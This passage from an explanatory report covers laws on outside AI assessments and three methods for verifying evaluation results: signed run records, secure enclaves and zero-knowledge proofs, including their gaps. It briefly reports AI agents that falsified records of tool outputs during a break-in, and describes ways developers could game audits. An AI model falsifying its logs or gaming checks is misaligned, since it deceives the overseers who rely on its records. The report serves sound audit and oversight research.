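On the published terms, Mowshowitz is right, but OpenAI may still extend the access, and Transluce intends to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry assessors could take secrets to rivals. This worry justifies screening assessors and controlling what they take off the premises. In the monitoring review, for example, the assessors used OpenAI's devices, which never left its premises. The worry is a weaker reason to control which employees assessors can speak to.

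### What the law requires

The legal rules for these assessments focus much more on whether they take place and what companies report about them than on publishing the evidence.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if they search for a qualified evaluator without finding one. Developers report in detail to the EU's AI Office, but the public gets at most a summary, from which developers can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

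California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks, including how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require developers to use outside evaluators, and readers cannot check the results from a summary alone.

Two other California bills dealt more directly with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and perhaps a lenient certifier. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors, which would help people identify auditors but not find out what evidence they saw.

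OpenAI has also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its November programme supports that commitment. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September.

More of the evidence may come out in court. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general says the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over documents and lawyers can question its staff under oath, powers that none of OpenAI's assessors has.

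## Signed records, secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Even assessors working inside an AI company may be unable to confirm that the model they are shown is the one customers use. Three technical methods are meant to replace some of the need to trust the company with evidence that anyone can check. Each links a score to a particular model and test, and can keep the model, the test or both secret. One relies on an outside service that signs a record of the run, another on a specially designed chip, and the third on a mathematical proof.

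### Signing a record of the run

Keita and Homan, who want every published experiment to come with a signed record, list six properties that a recording system needs:

- *Passivity.* It does not change the experiment.
- *Data blindness.* It never reads the dataset.
- *Execution binding.* It links the reported numbers to one run and to signs that the computer did a plausible amount of work.
- *Tamper evidence.* Any later change to the record invalidates the signature.
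- *Key separation.* The author does not hold the signing key.
- *Independent verifiability.* Anyone can check the record with a public key, without trusting the author.

Their own system, K-Veritas, is meant to meet these requirements. A researcher puts "kveritas run" in front of the usual command. An observer program then captures everything the experiment prints, picks out the scores, hashes the code before and after the run, and samples processor and graphics chip activity. At the end it hashes the whole record and sends only that hash to a signing service, which returns a signature. The researcher can publish the signed report, and anyone can check it on a website.

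The public registry held 43 records when Keita and Homan wrote about it. One covers a test of Mamba-370M, a small open language model, which scored 55.6% on LAMBADA and 69.5% on PIQA, two standard benchmarks. The run took just over five minutes, GPU use reached 97%, and the author made one recorded run and kept it. Another record covers a 1.8-second run with no measurable CPU or GPU activity. According to its report, there is too little data to judge whether the activity fits the results.

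K-Veritas can also record hashes of the model and the test data, which an auditor can later check without the author having to publish either.

#### What a signed record cannot exclude

Keita and Homan express the protection as a probability. If the observer made record R, the chance that anyone can get a different record past the check is at most

ε(signature) + ε(hash),

where the two terms are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero. But this bound applies only to changes made after the observer has written the record. The observer runs on the author's own computer, and the service signs a hash that it cannot read. Keita and Homan acknowledge that an author who tampers with the operating system can feed the observer false readings, and that a thief who steals the signing key can sign anything.

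The K-Veritas paper argues that an author who wants to fake a result has to run a script that does about as much computing as real research. That is a weaker deterrent for evaluations, because an evaluator could run the real model on the real test and add one line of code that prints 65% instead of 60%. The hardware activity would look normal. The record would include the altered code, but somebody would have to read it, and K-Veritas lets authors withhold files and publish only their hashes.

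Selective reporting is also possible. K-Veritas notifies the service whenever a run ends, even if it failed, so the final record shows the total number of runs. But an author could try twenty prompts on another computer and repeat only the best one under the observer, and the record would correctly show a single run.

Signed records have a further gap when the model is commercial. When the SWE-bench team tested GPT-5 mini, the team ran the harness itself, but the model ran on a company's servers. A signed record of that test could cover the harness, the tasks and the score, but not which model sent the replies.

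K-Veritas can also record what AI agents do. Each log entry includes the hash of the one before it, so the link for entry j is

ℓⱼ = Hash(eⱼ, ℓⱼ₋₁).

Changing, deleting or moving an entry changes every later link in the chain, including the last one, which the service signs. The software records each action before it takes effect. Such a chain would have been useful after the Hugging Face break-in, in which some agents falsified records of tool outputs. It would expose any change made after an entry was written, but not a false output that an agent planted before the software recorded it.

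### Running the test inside a sealed part of a computer

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the chip isolates from everything else. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to let a developer and an auditor run a test together without showing each other the model or the questions. The auditor first agrees on the test with a regulator. The audit then has five steps:

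1. *Start and measure.* The enclave starts from a published software image and generates a new pair of keys. The chip hashes the image, which engineers call measuring it, and signs the hash and the enclave's public key with a secret key that nobody should be able to extract from the chip.
2. *Load.* The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with that of the image they expect. Each then encrypts their own files, the model or the test, so that only this enclave can read them.
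3. *Run.* The enclave hashes both sets of files and runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the test code and the model from interfering with the rest of the software. It outputs one overall score.
4. *Sign and publish.* The chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. The statement goes into a public log, much like the logs of website certificates, and the enclave shuts down.
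5. *Verify.* Anyone can check the signature with the chip maker's public key. They can also rebuild the image from its source code and confirm that it matches the measurement.

Small mistakes in such a protocol can undo the guarantee. In the paper's pseudocode, the final statement includes the hashes of the model and the test but leaves out the score, although the text says it is included. This is probably an oversight, but if someone built the system exactly as the pseudocode describes, a dishonest developer could publish a false score next to a genuine signature.

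#### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (conversations that may provoke toxic replies). Memory was limited, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model without an enclave and the uncompressed model on a graphics chip.

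| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Time for 100,000 tokens | 15 hours | 14 hours | 8 minutes |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The times in the table are calculated from the speeds because the paper gives no total run time. The paper states that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip, but that ratio is for the processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the prices in the table give a ratio of about 48.

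Most of the extra cost comes from running language models on ordinary processors, which are slow at it. The enclave itself reduced speed by only 10%, though it required renting a machine that cost twice as much. Some graphics chips, including Nvidia's H100, now have secure modes. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished system using these chips could cost as little as five times as much as an ordinary run, but they did not build one.

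The largest models are harder to verify with secure hardware because they run on many chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that secure computing on graphics chips does not yet work across several chips, but it relies on an older source, so newer chips may have removed this limit. Even if they have, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a signed statement from one chip may give an auditor little information about a model spread over many.

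AI companies have also been slow to offer this protection to customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors' interfaces in September and found that none let customers use Nvidia's secure mode. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no way to run a model in an enclave.

#### Trusting the chip maker

An enclave moves trust from the developer to the chip maker. Anyone who holds the chip maker's signing keys could vouch for a test that never took place. Researchers have also demonstrated both physical and software-only attacks on such hardware. A checker can reject only chips whose flaws have been published. Physical attacks matter most when the company under test owns the machine, because it has both access and a motive.

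Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. This makes the score more credible but increases the risk of a leak, because each enclave holds a copy of the model and the test. Suppose there are three kinds of enclave, each with an independent 5% chance that somebody has secretly broken it. All three would have to be broken to confirm a false score, which has a probability of 0.05³, or about 0.01%. But a single broken enclave can leak the model and the test, and the chance that at least one is broken is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

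#### Audits with several parties

Real audits may involve more than one developer and one auditor. A government might supply secret questions while one company supplies the model and another the grading software, and none of them may want to show its files to the others. Earlier projects designed a new protocol for each arrangement and had to set up the chain of trust again every time.

*Cove*, a framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provides reusable parts. Each part runs a calculation in an enclave and produces a signed statement, which a later part can check before using the output. A group can therefore combine preparation, testing and use of a model into one sequence. The framework also covers cases where two parties want to verify the capabilities of each other's systems. Its developers have released the code and have run a confidential benchmark on Intel's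 enclave technology. This shows that the approach can work, but one benchmark is little evidence of how it would handle a dispute between real competitors.

### Proving a calculation without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. It needs no special chip or trusted witness. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could use such proofs to answer an auditor's questions about a model and its training data while keeping both hidden.

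The developer first publishes a *commitment*, which is a value computed from the model's weights, such as a hash of the weights and some random data. Nobody can work out the weights from this value, and the developer cannot later substitute other weights that match it.

To produce the *proof*, the developer rewrites the model's calculation as simple equations between whole numbers. For example, to show that 11/4 rounds to 3, the developer can supply the remainder 2 in

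2 × 11 + 4 = 2 × 4 × 3 + 2.

The remainder must be at least 0 and less than 8. A developer who claimed the answer was 4 would need a remainder of −6, which is outside that range. Such equations have to connect the hundreds of billions of numbers produced by one run of a large language model.

*Verification* is much faster than repeating the calculation. The proof system combines the equations into one polynomial, which is zero everywhere if they all hold and almost certainly nonzero somewhere if any fails. A polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere can be zero at no more than d points. The developer first commits to all the numbers, and the verifier then checks the polynomial at one of q points chosen at random, so a false calculation passes this check with a probability of at most d/q. For a degree of one million and 2¹²⁴ possible points, that is about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. In practice, the developer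 usually derives the points from a hash of the commitments, and can therefore produce the proof alone and publish it for anyone to check. Random numbers added to the proof keep it from revealing the weights.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' proofs hide the model's weights but reveal its architecture (how its layers are arranged). The cheapest audits cost $10 for a small recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier.

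#### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of how to prove evaluation results with zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that require no exchange of messages. They prove separately that the model produced each answer, then bundle the proofs with the hash of the model's weights. Anyone can then check the proofs and calculate the score. A developer who wants to hide the individual answers can add another proof that covers only the total.

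Proving one output of a small image classifier took 3.1 seconds. For nanoGPT, a language model with just 250,000 parameters, it took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, per token. At that speed, proving 500 one-token answers one after another would take 16 days. The developer also needed a 219-gigabyte key. Checking the proof for one token took 2.7 seconds.

Producing proofs has since become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a system that proves all the calculations of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics chip. The proof cost 6.4 cents, and checking it took at least 19 seconds on one processor core.

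The largest model proved so far appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's FlashProve system proved it in 2026. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 when proving 1,024-token passages in batches of 24, an average of 9 seconds per passage.

| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
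|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 9 seconds on average for 1,024 tokens | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware and proved somewhat different things, so the table shows the trend and not an exact ranking. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 of them would reveal everything, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are already public. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows the passage. That is enough for a multiple-choice answer. At the reported speed, 500 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each would take about 77 minutes on one chip, for a model 1.6 million times larger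 than nanoGPT. (Solberg's system competes with FlashProve, but these figures are flattering to it.)

Some papers that name a large model report proofs for only parts of it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) timed several components of DeepSeek-V3, and *NanoZK* (2026) timed small blocks like those in a language model. Proving a full run can take much longer than these timings suggest.

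#### Proofs about a slightly different model

Companies run language models with floating-point arithmetic, whose results depend on the order of the calculations. Proof systems need exact whole numbers, so Sable and FlashProve prove the computations of an integer version of the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time on a standard set of texts. The effect on benchmark scores can be smaller. The integer version of the related model Qwen3-32B scored 80.4% on MMLU, compared with 81.8% for the original.

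A company could avoid this mismatch by giving customers the integer version as well. Solberg built software for this that was about as fast as a common 8-bit version when serving one user at a time, but 21% slower at generating text for 32 users at once. It also took much longer to process the prompts.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that proves the floating-point calculation itself, allowing for rounding. To save time, the system checks only a random sample of the work. If a fraction s of the work is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. With half of the work wrong and 105 checks, this probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, small enough to remain safe even if a cheating company could try repeatedly. But under the default settings, the company could get just under half of the work wrong and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times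 as much computation. Song, an independent researcher, has tested the system mainly on small models. The argument that its latest version hides the model is incomplete.

Agent evaluations are harder to verify because a proof covers only the model's calculations, while a coding score also depends on the shell commands, the harness and the unit tests. South and colleagues note that it would be much harder to prove that model-written code ran correctly than to prove the model's answers. Agents' conversations are also long. Epoch AI allows 2 million new tokens per coding task, which would take five hours to prove at FlashProve's speed even if the system could handle such a long history without slowing down.

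### How the three methods compare

| | Signed run record | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a reader must still trust | The holder of the signing key, and the author not to tamper with the computer | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine | The designers and programmers of the proof system |
| What stays hidden | The model and the test from the public, but not from whoever runs the test | The model from the auditor and the test from the developer | The weights, and sometimes the architecture; the developer sees the test |
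| Extra cost for the most capable models | Very little | Perhaps five times an ordinary run on secure graphics chips; unproven across many chips | Roughly 40 to 90 times the computing time of an ordinary run |
| Maturity in late 2026 | Usable, with a few dozen public records | Chips on sale; audits at the prototype stage | Research systems that work on large models but short texts |

The range for zero-knowledge proofs combines two measurements. Solberg reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model. Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system needs to read the same text.

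A developer has to know the test questions to produce a zero-knowledge proof, so it could train on them before the next test. Only secure hardware protects both the model and the test when neither side trusts the other. For a small academic team with a downloadable model, a signed record is the most practical choice because it costs almost nothing and makes it harder to invent a result.

### Valid proofs of misleading results

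Signed records, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can all confirm a result from a flawed evaluation. Suppose a developer proves that its model refused all 500 harmful prompts in a secret test, but a wrong setting had caused the model to return nothing and the grader counted empty replies as refusals. All three methods would still confirm the result, because the model did produce those outputs and the grader did report 100%. South and colleagues accept that a proof of this kind is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

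Secrecy can make errors in a test harder to find. Kirgis and colleagues discovered that half of an airline test was faulty by reading the logs and the tasks, but the enclave in *Attestable Audits* outputs only an overall score. It could also output the full logs, encrypted for an independent assessor. A valid proof also doesn't show how many other runs the developer kept private, unless the developer had to register every run in advance.

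#### Linking the tested model to the deployed one

A proof about one model is not evidence about another. A developer could test a cautious version, obtain a valid proof that it refuses harmful requests, and then give customers a version that answers such requests. To rule this out, customers need evidence that the model they are using has the same hash as the tested model.

Schnabl and colleagues do this with a second enclave. It downloads the signed audit statement, hashes the model the company loads, and shuts down if the hash does not match the one in the statement. Each reply to the customer comes with a signed statement that links the model, prompt, answer and audit score.

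As an exception, their system lets a company audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, as long as an enclave has confirmed that the compressed model was made from the full one. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the full model running on a GPU. Such a gap could make a test for dangerous capabilities misleading, because the audited model could fall below a threshold that the deployed one exceeds.

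South and colleagues propose that customers challenge individual replies, so that the company doesn't have to prove every one. The company answers immediately and, if challenged, later proves that the reply came from the tested model. If the company secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies and could not predict which ones customers would challenge, 300 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of exposing it. This costs far less than proving every reply, but somebody has to pay for the challenges.

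Matching the weights is not enough, because GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, even though its weights were presumably the same in every run. The hash in the audit statement would therefore also have to cover the system prompt, tools, memory settings and safeguards. Companies change these often, and each change would require a new test or a good argument that the old result still applies.
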